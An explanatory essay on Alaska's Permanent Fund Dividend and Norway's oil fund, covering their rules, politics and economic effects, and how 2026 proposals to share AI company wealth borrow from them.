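# Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend and Norway's oil fund as precedents for distributing AI windfalls

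## Alaska's Permanent Fund and its yearly dividend

A resource rent is the revenue from a natural resource that is left after all extraction costs, including a normal return on the capital invested. A government that owns oil fields can collect much of this rent, and some governments, including Alaska's and Norway's, have saved part of it in a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a state owns and runs for public purposes. Norway spends the returns through its state budget and pays no individual dividend. Alaska has sent part of the returns to its residents in equal yearly payments, the Permanent Fund Dividend, since 1982. No other American state has run anything so close to a basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no test of means or work.

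The two funds come up in debates about AI because some people expect advanced AI to bring very large profits to a few firms while making many people's work worth less. Oil is a precedent because it also brought sudden gains, which governments spread more widely. Several people, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have pointed to Alaska's fund.

### Saving the oil money

In 1969, soon after the discovery of oil at Prudhoe Bay on Alaska's north coast, the state sold drilling leases there for $900 million. The state budget that year was $124 million, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), a ruling on the dividend. The state spent the lease money on infrastructure and social programmes, and by 1975 people wanted to know where it had gone. In *Permanent Fund Has Been Permanent for 50 Years*, Persily (2026) quotes what Terry Gardiner, a state representative,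 asked in newspapers that April: "What happened to the $900 million from Prudhoe Bay?" With a pipeline under construction and far more money on its way, a fund that could not be spent through yearly budgets looked like a sensible precaution.

Creating the Permanent Fund took a constitutional amendment, because Alaska's constitution forbids dedicating state revenue to a particular purpose. Voters approved the amendment in 1976 by 75,588 to 38,518, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations*. At least 25% of the state's mineral royalties, lease rentals, bonuses and related federal payments must go into the fund, and a later statute raises the share to 50% for leases issued after 1979.

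A royalty is the landowner's share of what comes out of the ground. The rule did not cover oil taxes, which the state levies as a government and not as a landowner. According to Cole's *The Permanent Fund at 50*, the Senate passed a version without them on the last day of the 1976 session, and the House accepted it to avoid losing the fund altogether. The omission was large. In fiscal 1981, only $400 million of the state's $3.7 billion in petroleum revenue, about 11%, went into the fund automatically. The legislature chose to add another $900 million that year.

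The first deposit, on February 28, 1977, was $734,000. The trustees' anniversary statement, the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Half a Century of the Alaska Permanent Fund*, mistakenly gives it as $734 million. The Corporation's history and annual report both have the smaller figure, and oil did not start flowing through the pipeline until later in 1977. Even in fiscal 2026, royalties added only $535 million to the fund.

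The Corporation is a state agency that the legislature created in 1980 to invest the money. It now invests around the world in shares, bonds, property and private companies. Six trustees oversee it: the state's commissioner of revenue, the head of one other department, and four members of the public with experience in finance or business. They have no say over what the state spends.

The Corporation runs a single portfolio but divides it between two accounts. The constitution allows the state to invest the principal but not spend it, and only another amendment could change that. Realised earnings, meaning cash income plus profits on assets sold, go into the Earnings Reserve Account, which the legislature may spend by majority vote. The fund stood at $91.9 billion on June 30, 2026, after a return of 12.42% for the year, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves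 Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). Including each account's unrealised gains, the principal was $73.8 billion and the Earnings Reserve Account $18.1 billion.

*49 Forward* (2025), the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's annual report for the previous year, shows that oil royalties make up 34% of all contributions to the fund's principal. Special appropriations make up 19%, and the other 47% is "inflation proofing", a transfer from the Earnings Reserve Account that maintains the principal's purchasing power. Since most of the special appropriations also came from earnings, most of the contributions are investment income that earlier legislatures chose not to spend.

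### The equal dividend

The first dividend law, passed in 1980, entitled each adult to $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959, so a one-year resident would get $50 and someone who had lived there throughout would get $1,050. The Zobels, a couple who had arrived in 1978, sued over the unequal treatment. The state replied that the scale gave people a reason to stay, rewarded their past contributions and encouraged prudent management of the fund. On the last point, it argued that residents who expected to split the income equally with a growing number of newcomers would press for quick, risky returns while their own shares were still large.

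The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down in June 1982, with one justice dissenting. The majority held that the goals of keeping people in Alaska and managing the fund prudently could not explain extra payments for years that had already passed, and that rewarding past residence was not a legitimate purpose. If it were, a state could also vary university fees or taxes by length of residence.

Alaska switched to equal payments and sent out the first, of $1,000 each, that same year. Winfree (2017), in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, sets out the formula that has been in the statutes ever since. The Corporation adds up the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years and takes 21% of the total. Half of that amount goes to a dividend fund, which the Department of Revenue divides by the number of eligible residents, broadly everyone who lived in Alaska for the whole of the qualifying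 year, children included:

dividend = (0.5 × 0.21 × five years' net income) ÷ eligible residents

This gives residents slightly more than half of an average year's realised earnings. Those earnings totalled $25.0 billion over the five years to June 2025, which works out to about $2.6 billion for dividends.

### How the formula lost its force

The legislature appropriated money for the dividend every year from 1982, partly to avoid breaking the ban on dedicated revenue. In 2016, when the state was short of money after oil prices fell, legislators again approved the formula amount, an estimated $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half, leaving $695.65 million, and each resident received $1,022.

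Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued. The 1976 amendment sends the fund's income to the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law", and they argued that these words let the legislature commit income to dividends permanently. The transfer would then need no yearly appropriation, leaving the governor nothing to veto. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected the argument in August 2017. Winfree wrote for the court that the amendment had made no exception for the legislature's use of the fund's income, so the dividend had to go through the ordinary budget process, where the governor could veto it. The dividend formula stayed in the statutes but was unenforceable.

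In 2018 the legislature began using the fund to pay for government as well. The Alaska Legislature's *Conference CS for Senate Bill No. 26* (2018) set the yearly withdrawal, called the percent-of-market-value draw, at 5.25% of the fund's average market value. The Alaska Department of Law noted in its review that the rate would fall to 5% from July 2021. The law did not change the dividend formula, according to *Legislature passes Permanent Fund bill* (Bailey, 2018). Alaska therefore has a formula for the dividend and a cap on the total draw, but no rule for dividing the draw between the dividend and other spending.

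The draw is 5% of the fund's average value over the first five of the preceding six fiscal years. For fiscal 2027, which began in July 2026, those years are 2021 to 2025. The fund's values for those years were $81.5 billion, $75.9 billion, $77.6 billion, $80.0 billion and $84.7 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. They average $79.9 billion, which makes the draw $4.0 billion. Leaving out the latest year lets lawmakers know the sum well before they write the budget. Averaging also softens the effect of a bad year in the markets. If the fund had been worth a fifth less at the end of one of the five years, the draw would have been only about 4% smaller.

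The dividend now takes a smaller share of the draw. The first draw, for fiscal 2019, was $2.7 billion, and more than a third of it, about $1 billion, went to a $1,600 dividend, the Peninsula Clarion reported. For fiscal 2027, the Legislative Finance Division (2026) records a dividend appropriation of $674 million, or 17% of the draw. The rest pays for schools, troopers and other state services. The fund's transfer now makes up about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted general revenue, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), a summary of the Corporation's annual report for fiscal 2026.

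Alaska's politicians argue over the split every spring. For 2025, Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed paying the full statutory dividend, an estimated $3,892 per person according to a budget summary from NASBO, the national association of state budget officers, but residents got $1,000. The full dividend would have cost $2.6 billion, almost 70% of that year's draw. In April 2026 the House voted 21 to 19 for a budget with a $1,500 dividend (Smith, 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*). The later compromise included a $1,000 dividend, a $200 energy payment and $144 million more for education, according to Sabbatini. The extra $200 came from unexpected oil revenue, not from the fund (Miami Herald, *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*). The Permanent Fund Dividend Division (2026) confirmed the total of $1,200 in September.

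People who want the full dividend back see the reductions as in effect a tax. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, argues that they hurt middle- and lower-income families most, because these families have little other investment income. The middle fifth of US households received about $1,300 from interest, dividends and rent in 2024, compared with about $10,200 for the top fifth. An equal cut does take a bigger share of a smaller income. But Alaska has had no personal income tax since 1980, and restoring the full dividend would mean bringing one back, finding other revenue or cutting services that poorer families also use.

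### Inflation proofing and the plan to merge the accounts

Budget pressure has also affected the principal, which keeps none of its realised gains, so inflation erodes it unless the legislature moves some earnings back. Alaska News reports that lawmakers repealed a $1.0 billion transfer for fiscal 2025 and made none for fiscal 2026, a shortfall that the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation put at $1.5 billion in September and $1.6 billion in its annual report. The House's first draft of the fiscal 2027 budget removed another transfer, of $1.49 billion, according to a summary of the Alaska Legislature's *HB 263*. When a transfer is missed, the money stays in the fund's Earnings Reserve Account, where a simple majority of the legislature can spend it.

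For more than 20 years, the trustees have wanted to remove the problem by merging the two accounts into one endowment and writing a limit on the yearly draw into the constitution. Jason Brune, who chairs the board, said in a statement from the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation that the board's public trustees and outside advisers unanimously called this the fund's most urgent issue. A merged fund would need no inflation-proofing votes, because earnings above the draw would stay in it. The constitution would protect 95% of the fund each year, compared with about 80% today, the share held as principal.

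The trustees also worry that the state could run out of money it is allowed to spend while the fund still holds tens of billions of dollars. The draw can come only from the Earnings Reserve Account, and realised earnings vary widely from year to year. In one of the five years to June 2025 they were just $2.5 billion, less than the draw in any of those years. This seems to me the best reason for the change, but it is less pressing after the record earnings of fiscal 2026. The account then held $10.6 billion in realised earnings, on top of the $4.0 billion already set aside for the next draw.

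Merging also has risks. The constitution now forbids spending the principal, but a merged fund would pay out up to 5% of its total value every year, including old royalty deposits, even after markets had fallen. If the return after inflation averaged less than 5%, the fund would shrink. The trustees' target is inflation plus 5%, and the fund barely met it over the ten years to June 2025, returning 8.08% a year against a target of 8.06%. The Senate Finance Committee evidently had doubts about the rate. In March it introduced the Alaska Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 274* (2026), which would lower the draw in steps, reaching 4.5% in July 2032, according to BillTrack50. A merger would also remove a reserve that lawmakers can spend from in an emergency. The trustees' plan leaves the size of the dividend to the legislature, so it offers little to Alaskans who want the formula back. Any amendment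 needs a two-thirds vote in both houses before it goes to voters.

### Work, poverty, spending and crime

Economists are interested in the dividend because a whole population receives it and expects to keep receiving it, conditions that a short trial with a few hundred people cannot reproduce.

The best-known study of the dividend's effect on work is Jones and Marinescu's *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). To estimate what would have happened without the dividend, they built a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted mix of other states whose labour markets had resembled Alaska's before 1982. They found no effect on the share of people in work, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. They argue that some people work less when they receive money, but everyone's extra spending creates jobs in local shops and services, and the two effects roughly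 cancel out. An obvious weakness of the method here is that Alaska is a single case and went through an oil boom and an oil bust in the same decade that the payments began.

Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2023), in *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes*, avoided that problem by using year-to-year changes in the dividend's size. They too found that employers wanted more labour after a payment while some residents, mainly women, offered less. On balance, an extra $1,000 per person shrank the labour market slightly, by about 0.8% over a year.

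*Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (Berman and Reamey, 2016) estimated that the dividend lifted 15,000 to 25,000 people above the federal poverty line each year, depending on the size of the payment. Official statistics understate this effect because surveys record dividend income poorly. To correct for this, *Resource Rents, Universal Basic Income, and Poverty among Alaska's Indigenous Peoples* (Berman, 2018) rebuilt family incomes from household records and compared poverty rates with and without the dividend. It found that the dividend substantially reduced poverty among rural Alaska Native families, with larger reductions among children and elders, but that the effect had faded over time.

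*Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers* (Kueng, 2018) tracked spending through the account records of people who used a personal finance service. They spent about 25 cents of each dividend dollar on everyday goods and services within three months of receiving it. Textbook theory predicts that spending should hardly change when the dividend arrives, because households know months ahead that it is coming. The richest households responded most, spending more than 50 cents of each dollar even though they had plenty of savings. The payment is so small relative to their income that they lose almost nothing by failing to plan around it.

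*Universal Cash and Crime* (Watson, Guettabi and Reimer, 2020) compared daily police reports from Anchorage, the state's largest city, before and after payment dates. Substance-abuse incidents rose by 14% the day after the payment and by 10% over the following four weeks. Property crime fell by 8%, and violent crime did not change. Over a full year the differences were small, and their estimated cost was a tiny share of the total paid out.

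### From $1,000 to an income to live on

All these results concern a payment too small to live on. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, about a twentieth of the federal poverty guideline for a single person in Alaska, which was roughly $19,500. Few people would leave a job for $1,000, so steady employment in Alaska is weak evidence about what they would do with $20,000. It does count against the idea that even small unconditional payments discourage work.

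Most of the fund's investments are outside Alaska, so the dividend brings spending power into the state without taxing residents. A country that funded a basic income by taxing its own residents and firms would be moving spending power around within its economy, so the boost to local jobs that Jones and Marinescu describe would probably be weaker. The rise in substance abuse after payday is also hard to generalize to a monthly income, because it follows a lump sum that arrives across the city at once.

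The total cost is the harder limit. Paying each recipient $19,500 a year would cost Alaska about $12 billion to $13 billion, more than three times the fund's entire draw and roughly equal to the whole state budget.

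## Norway's oil fund and its spending rule

Norwegians call their Government Pension Fund Global the oil fund. It was worth NOK 22,014 billion on September 30, 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is more than $2 trillion, over 20 times the size of Alaska's fund, and about NOK 3.9 million for each of Norway's 5.6 million residents. Residents receive no cheques from the fund, and a guideline sets how much of it parliament should spend.

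### How oil money reaches the fund

Norway taxes petroleum profits at 78%. Oil companies pay the ordinary corporate tax of 22% and then a special petroleum tax of 71.8% on what remains. A company with a profit of NOK 100 pays NOK 22 in corporate tax and NOK 56 in special tax, and keeps NOK 22. Companies still invest because they can deduct their investments from the special tax base immediately. The state therefore bears most of the cost of a new field as well as taking most of the profit, so a field worth developing before tax should still be worth developing after it.

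The state also holds direct stakes in many fields and pipelines, pays its share of their costs and receives its share of the income. It owns 67% of Equinor, the country's largest oil company, and collects dividends.

The Norwegian state earns almost as much from owning petroleum assets as from taxing petroleum. *Fiscal policy in 2026*, a chapter of the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's budget proposal for that year, puts petroleum taxes at NOK 302.5 billion and other petroleum revenue, mostly from the state's fields and its Equinor shares, at NOK 254.9 billion. Subtracting NOK 36.1 billion of expenses leaves NOK 521.3 billion.

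All of this net cash flow goes into the fund, whereas Alaska must save only a quarter of its royalties and none of its oil taxes. Each year the Norwegian government then withdraws enough to cover the non-oil deficit, the gap between its spending and its revenue from everything except petroleum. For 2026 the ministry expected to withdraw NOK 452.2 billion, so the fund would keep NOK 69.1 billion of the new oil money. This arrangement prevents a government from saving oil money while borrowing to cover ordinary spending.

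Before Norway had an oil fund, its governments spent heavily and borrowed against future oil income in the 1970s, following the discovery of the large Ekofisk field in 1969. Wages and prices rose, and other exporters became less competitive. The oil price collapsed in 1986, and a recession and a banking crisis followed. Parliament passed the law creating the fund in 1990, but the state ran deficits in the early 1990s, so the Ministry of Finance did not make the first deposit until 1996.

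The fund invests only outside Norway. Spending so much money at home would push up prices and the krone, and buying Norwegian companies would tie the country's savings to an economy that already depends on oil. The restriction also keeps politicians from using the fund to rescue local firms. A separate state fund, worth NOK 417 billion at the end of 2025, invests in Norway and the other Nordic countries.

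### The fiscal rule

In 2001 Jens Stoltenberg's government introduced a fiscal rule that the state should, over time, spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, then estimated at 4% a year. *Government reins in Oil Fund use*, from Norway's News in English, reported that Prime Minister Erna Solberg's government proposed a lower figure in February 2017, which it considered more realistic. The rate fell to 3% starting with the 2018 budget. On a fund of today's size, the difference between 4% and 3% is about NOK 220 billion a year.

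The rule is a guideline that parliament can depart from by an ordinary majority. It applies to the structural non-oil deficit, an estimate of what the deficit would be without the effects of the business cycle and other temporary factors. In 2026 this figure was much larger than the expected withdrawal. A change in how employers pay over income tax brought in unusually high revenue that year, so the ministry added back NOK 94.2 billion for special accounting matters of this kind. It also added NOK 19.4 billion for unusually high income from the central bank and NOK 13.6 billion for taxes and unemployment benefits:

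452.2 + 94.2 + 19.4 + 13.6 = NOK 579.4 billion

In a recession, tax revenue falls, more people claim unemployment benefit, and the state withdraws more from the fund. The rule adjusts for these changes in taxes and benefits, so the larger withdrawal doesn't count as extra spending. A government can also deliberately spend more than 3% of the fund to support the economy, as Norway did during the pandemic in 2020. If the fund loses value, the rule allows the state to adjust its spending gradually over several years.

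Governments are supposed to spend less than 3% of the fund in ordinary years so that they can spend more in bad ones. The ministry has estimated that spending 2.7% in normal times would bring the average over good and bad years to about 3%. Alaska averages its fund's value over five years, while Norway measures spending against the fund's value at the start of a single year and relies on politicians' judgment to smooth out the swings. Those swings can be large even within a few weeks. In 2025 the fund fell from above NOK 20,000 billion in February to just under NOK 18,000 billion in April.

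### What the money pays for

For 2027, 3% of the fund's value at the end of September would be about NOK 660 billion. The government proposed spending NOK 608.4 billion, or 2.7% of the value it expected (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026). The minority Labour government needed other parties' votes to pass its budget, and a deal on November 25 added NOK 7.4 billion (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Budsjettavtalen*, 2026). The total of NOK 615.8 billion is 2.8% of the September value, or about NOK 110,000 per resident.

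That is more than $10,000 each, but the money goes into the general budget along with ordinary tax revenue. Fund money covered an estimated 27% of central government spending in 2026. About a third of the budget goes to the National Insurance Scheme, which pays pensions and supports people who are ill, according to the Norwegian Government's *The National Budget 2026*. The rest pays for hospitals, defence, grants to local councils and other services.

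The November deal gives an idea of what the last few billion kroner buy. The parties agreed on a maximum childcare price of NOK 1,000, a monthly public transport pass for NOK 499 in every county, cover for 75% of necessary dental treatment for people over 75, and a cut in the diesel tax. A family with small children will get more from this package than a single person who walks to work, whereas equal cheques would give each resident the same amount. Norwegians also receive their share as services even if they would have spent the money on something else.

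### Who controls the fund

Parliament endorses the decisions that most affect the fund's risk, above all the proportion invested in shares, which is now 70%. The Ministry of Finance sets a benchmark index of thousands of companies and bonds. Norges Bank Investment Management, a branch of the central bank, chooses the individual investments. It may depart from the index within limits, and ministers cannot tell it which companies to buy.

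According to the Norwegian Government's 2026 white paper, about 97% of the fund's value comes from the money paid in and the return on the benchmark. The manager's own investment choices added more than NOK 400 billion after costs between 1998 and 2024, but in 2025 the fund did slightly worse than the benchmark. Parliament's choice of how much to hold in shares has mattered far more. Parliament's involvement should also make it harder for parties that approved the risk to demand a sale when markets fall.

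The fund may not own more than 10% of the voting shares in any listed company, except property companies. It usually owns far less, because it spreads its money across more than 7,000 companies in nearly 70 countries, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). It votes at shareholder meetings and talks to boards, but the government describes it as a financial investor and does not use it to direct industries.

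### The pause on ethical exclusions

Until November 2025, an independent Council on Ethics advised Norges Bank, the central bank, on which companies the fund should exclude. Norges Bank made the final decision. It excluded some companies for their products, such as nuclear weapons or tobacco, and others for their conduct, such as contributing to serious human rights abuses.

The war in Gaza strained this system. In August 2025 the fund sold its stakes in some Israeli companies after an outcry in Norway. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet also supplied technology to Israel, and Stoltenberg warned that the ethical rules could force the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's largest companies. Without them, the fund could no longer properly track the whole market. The United States, where the fund has more than half of its investments, might also retaliate. The central bank's governor, Ida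 Wolden Bache, warned that practices that build confidence in the fund at home could weaken its position abroad, according to Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*.

On November 4, parliament asked the government to review the ethical framework. Three days later the ministry appointed a committee and brought in temporary guidelines. Under these, Norges Bank cannot exclude any more companies on ethical grounds, according to *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by ICAN Norge, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. The council still monitors companies, but it now reports its concerns to Norges Bank so the bank can raise them with the companies.

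The committee, led by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, reported on October 15, 2026. It proposed that Norges Bank should normally try to change a company's behaviour before excluding it. The council would still assess companies independently but would no longer recommend what to do about them. The committee would also let the fund invest in nuclear weapons producers from allied nuclear states that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as the United States. Under its proposals, economic considerations could sometimes override ethical ones. Tveitdal (2026) reported in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that critics said this change would weaken the fund's climate requirements.

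These proposals would make it easier to keep a large technology company in the fund, since Norges Bank could choose to engage with the company even where the council saw a serious risk. They are not yet policy, and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said the government would make its own proposal after a public consultation, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (News in English, 2026). The Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes Labour needs for its budget, condemned the idea of investing in nuclear weapons producers.

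### The fund's stake in AI

Norway already has a stake in AI through the fund's shareholdings. Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet and Amazon have been among the largest, because the fund holds companies roughly in proportion to their market value. As their shares rise faster than the rest of the market, they make up more of the fund even if it doesn't buy more of them. In February 2026 the ministry asked Norges Bank to analyse how concentrated the share portfolio had become.

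In a 2025 stress test, Norges Bank Investment Management estimated that a severe correction in AI shares could cut the fund's value by about 35%. A loss of that size from the September 2026 value would leave about NOK 14,300 billion. The spending agreed for 2027 would then be 4.3% of the fund, and returning to 3% would mean spending almost NOK 190 billion less from the fund each year, equal to more than 8% of the 2026 state budget.

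The state would not have to do this at once, because the fiscal rule allows it to adjust over several years. But that works best if markets recover quickly. Stoltenberg has said that share prices could take many years to recover after a crisis like the one in 1973, according to MojaNorwegia, a news site for Poles in Norway. The fund was meant to protect public spending from swings in the oil price. It has done so partly by exposing that spending to the stock market, and in an AI crash the fund would lose value along with AI companies.

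### Has the fund made Norway careless?

Martin Bech Holte, an economist and former head of McKinsey's Norwegian office, argued in a 2025 book, *Landet som ble for rikt* ("The country that became too rich"), that the fund has made Norway spend carelessly. In his account, having so much money lets politicians avoid hard choices, so they approve expensive projects with little benefit and put off reforms. He connects this to weak productivity growth and a welfare system that leaves too many people outside work.

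The budget figures partly support him. In 2026 prices, fund spending rose by almost a third, from NOK 438 billion in 2024 to a planned NOK 579 billion in 2026. Its share of central government spending rose from 21.5% to 26.8%. Yet it rose only from 2.6% to 2.8% of the fund's value, so governments could spend much more and still follow the rule. Because the limit grows with the stock market, it does little to restrain spending when shares are doing well.

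Some of the increase came from support for Ukraine rather than careless habits. Parliament raised that support sharply in 2025, and the government has proposed another NOK 85 billion for 2027, of which NOK 50 billion will stay outside the Norwegian economy, according to the Labour Party's budget summary, *Arbeiderparti-regjeringens forslag til statsbudsjett* (2026). The original 2026 budget included modest growth in the state's other underlying spending, with the total up 1% after inflation.

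The link to productivity is harder to establish. Productivity growth also slowed in many rich countries without an oil fund after the 2008 financial crisis, and Norway's unemployment rate is only about 2%. It is also unclear what Norway would have done with its oil money without the fund. Norway's borrowing in the 1970s suggests that governments might have spent more of the money, and sooner.

The fiscal rule limits how much parliament can take from the fund, but it does not guarantee that the money is well spent. Parliament still has to decide whether a tunnel or a tax cut is worth the money. In February 2026 the government's fiscal advisory council criticised the budget's reliance on one-off revenue and set out possible savings of NOK 40 billion, according to MojaNorwegia's *Experts Criticize Norway's Budget. They Calculate How to Save 40 Billion Kroner*.

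## AI proposals that cite the two funds

Norway's fund bought its stakes in AI companies on the stock market. Since 2019, researchers, politicians and company heads have proposed ways for the public to get a share of AI wealth without paying for it. Several of the 2026 plans cite Alaska or Norway as a model but copy only some features of either fund.

### Two proposals from before the boom

The Windfall Clause is a proposed binding promise by AI firms to give away a rising share of any extremely large profits. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues wanted firms to sign while such profits were still a remote possibility. The clause has brackets like those of income tax, but they are based on a firm's profit as a percentage of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

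| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion:

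24.12 + 464 = $488.12 billion

O'Keefe and colleagues consider a firm with a 1% chance of ever earning enough to owe $488 billion a year, a little under 10% of its profit. They put the present cost of the promise at about $649 million, even if the firm then had to pay that sum every year forever. They argue that company directors could lawfully agree to this, because American courts judge a decision by what was reasonable when the directors made it. But at a 10% chance the same promise would cost about $6.5 billion, so firms have less reason to sign as the profits become more likely.

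The money would go to benefit humanity broadly, whereas Alaska and Norway spend theirs on their own residents. The paper leaves open who would distribute the money. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxing the profits might be better overall, but they think individual firms are easier to persuade than political majorities. They mention neither oil fund. No AI firm appears to have adopted the clause.

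Sam Altman's essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) proposed a tax-funded American Equity Fund, which Congress never enacted. Each year, large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. Every adult citizen would receive a yearly payment in money and shares, which Altman thought could reach $13,500 within a decade. Alaska also pays everyone equally, but it keeps the fund's assets and pays out only money.

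### OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggested a Public Wealth Fund, a sovereign wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay them directly, as Alaska does. The company called this and the paper's other ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By June, discussions had turned to OpenAI donating shares to start the fund, according to a CNBC report summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026). A gift would cost taxpayers nothing, but the government would probably need permission from Congress to hold shares in private companies, as Fortune (2026) noted.

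The AI company Anthropic has suggested national sovereign wealth funds "with stakes in AI", according to *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of a Senate bill. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reported that Anthropic has also supported investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* quotes a June essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which he wrote that taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Taxing the companies would raise money as Norway does, but the money would be paid to individuals.

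On June 5 President Donald Trump told reporters that AI companies could give "pieces" to the American public, which would become "a partner", and that people would like AI better as a result. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* describes a Semafor report that officials had discussed either putting AI shares into Trump Accounts, new investment accounts for children, or using a sovereign wealth fund. The fund would be closer to Alaska's model.

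Trump proposed an American sovereign wealth fund in February 2025 but made little progress with it. Instead, federal agencies bought stakes in individual companies. Schena (2026) counts 30 such deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion, in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*. Any income from these stakes goes to the government and isn't reserved for a particular use. If the government took a stake in an AI company on the same terms, the income would not have to fund a dividend, as in Alaska, or be subject to a spending limit, as in Norway.

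### Sanders's tax on shares

The most detailed plan is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he introduced on June 18. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, cites funds "from Norway to Alaska" as precedents.

The bill would require the largest AI companies to pay a one-time 50% tax in shares. It would cover any company with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. The tax would apply 90 days after the bill became law or, for companies that passed the threshold later, 90 days after they passed it. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business, so that the public got half of the AI business only.

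Other provisions deal with avoidance. A company could not escape by moving its headquarters abroad if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders stayed the same. Customers who bought more than $25 million of AI services would have to report the purchases to the tax authorities. Some founders would have a strong reason to stay just below the threshold, because a start-up would owe nothing at $199 million in AI sales and half its shares at $200 million.

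Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so the companies it taxed would have to be worth about $14 trillion together. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March, and half of that would be only about 6% of the fund. Most of the rest would presumably come from chipmakers and the AI businesses of the big technology companies.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund. The president would nominate its seven members from a list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. The commission would have a chair, a vice chair and one member each for labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety.

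The commission would vote the fund's shares. Sanders also wants the government to have equal representation on each company's board, according to Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan*. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority, but it would need other shareholders' support to pass one. Norway's fund, with its small stakes, is far more passive.

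The payout resembles Alaska's. Each year the fund would provide 5% of its average market value for direct payments and other purposes such as health care, education and housing. Sanders's office says this could start at more than $1,000 per person. But Roll Call reports that the bill only authorises yearly appropriations, so Congress would still have to approve the money, as Alaska's legislature does for the dividend.

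The fund also could not sell its shares, so its cash would have to come from the dividends that companies pay. For the fund to collect 5% of $7 trillion, or $350 billion, the companies would have to pay their other shareholders the same amount, making $700 billion a year in all. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. Alaska avoids this problem because it can sell investments and spend the profits.

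Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the yearly payments would still fall, and people who depended on them would lose income.

### Altman's 5% plan

In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had proposed having every leading American AI developer put 5% of its equity into a vehicle modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* puts OpenAI's contribution at about $42.6 billion, a tenth of what Sanders's bill would take from the company. According to Quartz, the plan would also cover Anthropic, Google and Meta, but none had agreed to take part.

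The plan is modeled on Alaska's common fund and, at least in outline, its dividend. Alaska's fund is diversified, but a fund that held only AI companies would rise and fall with a single industry unless it sold some of its shares and bought other investments. Altman's talks with the government were at an early stage, and Axios reported that the shares might instead go into Trump Accounts.

Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour. OpenAI had just delayed the full release of a new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. These motives would not make the shares worth less to the public, but they are a reason to look closely at what the companies would get in return.

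### Gerstner and voluntary gifts

Brad Gerstner, founder of the investment firm Altimeter Capital, promotes Trump Accounts as a way to spread share ownership through private gifts. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each child born from 2025 to 2028, and families, companies and donors can add more. Gerstner predicted that businesses and philanthropists would commit over $100 billion more within a year, according to Fox Business' *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts*.

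Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, has given company shares to the accounts of two million children. Fortune (2026) reported that the gift is for children aged 11 to 17 in areas with lower average incomes, with some preference for those near Shotwell's home in central Texas. At a Milken Institute (2026) panel in May, one speaker argued that opponents of wealth taxes needed to offer an alternative, and that the accounts would reassure parents anxious about AI.

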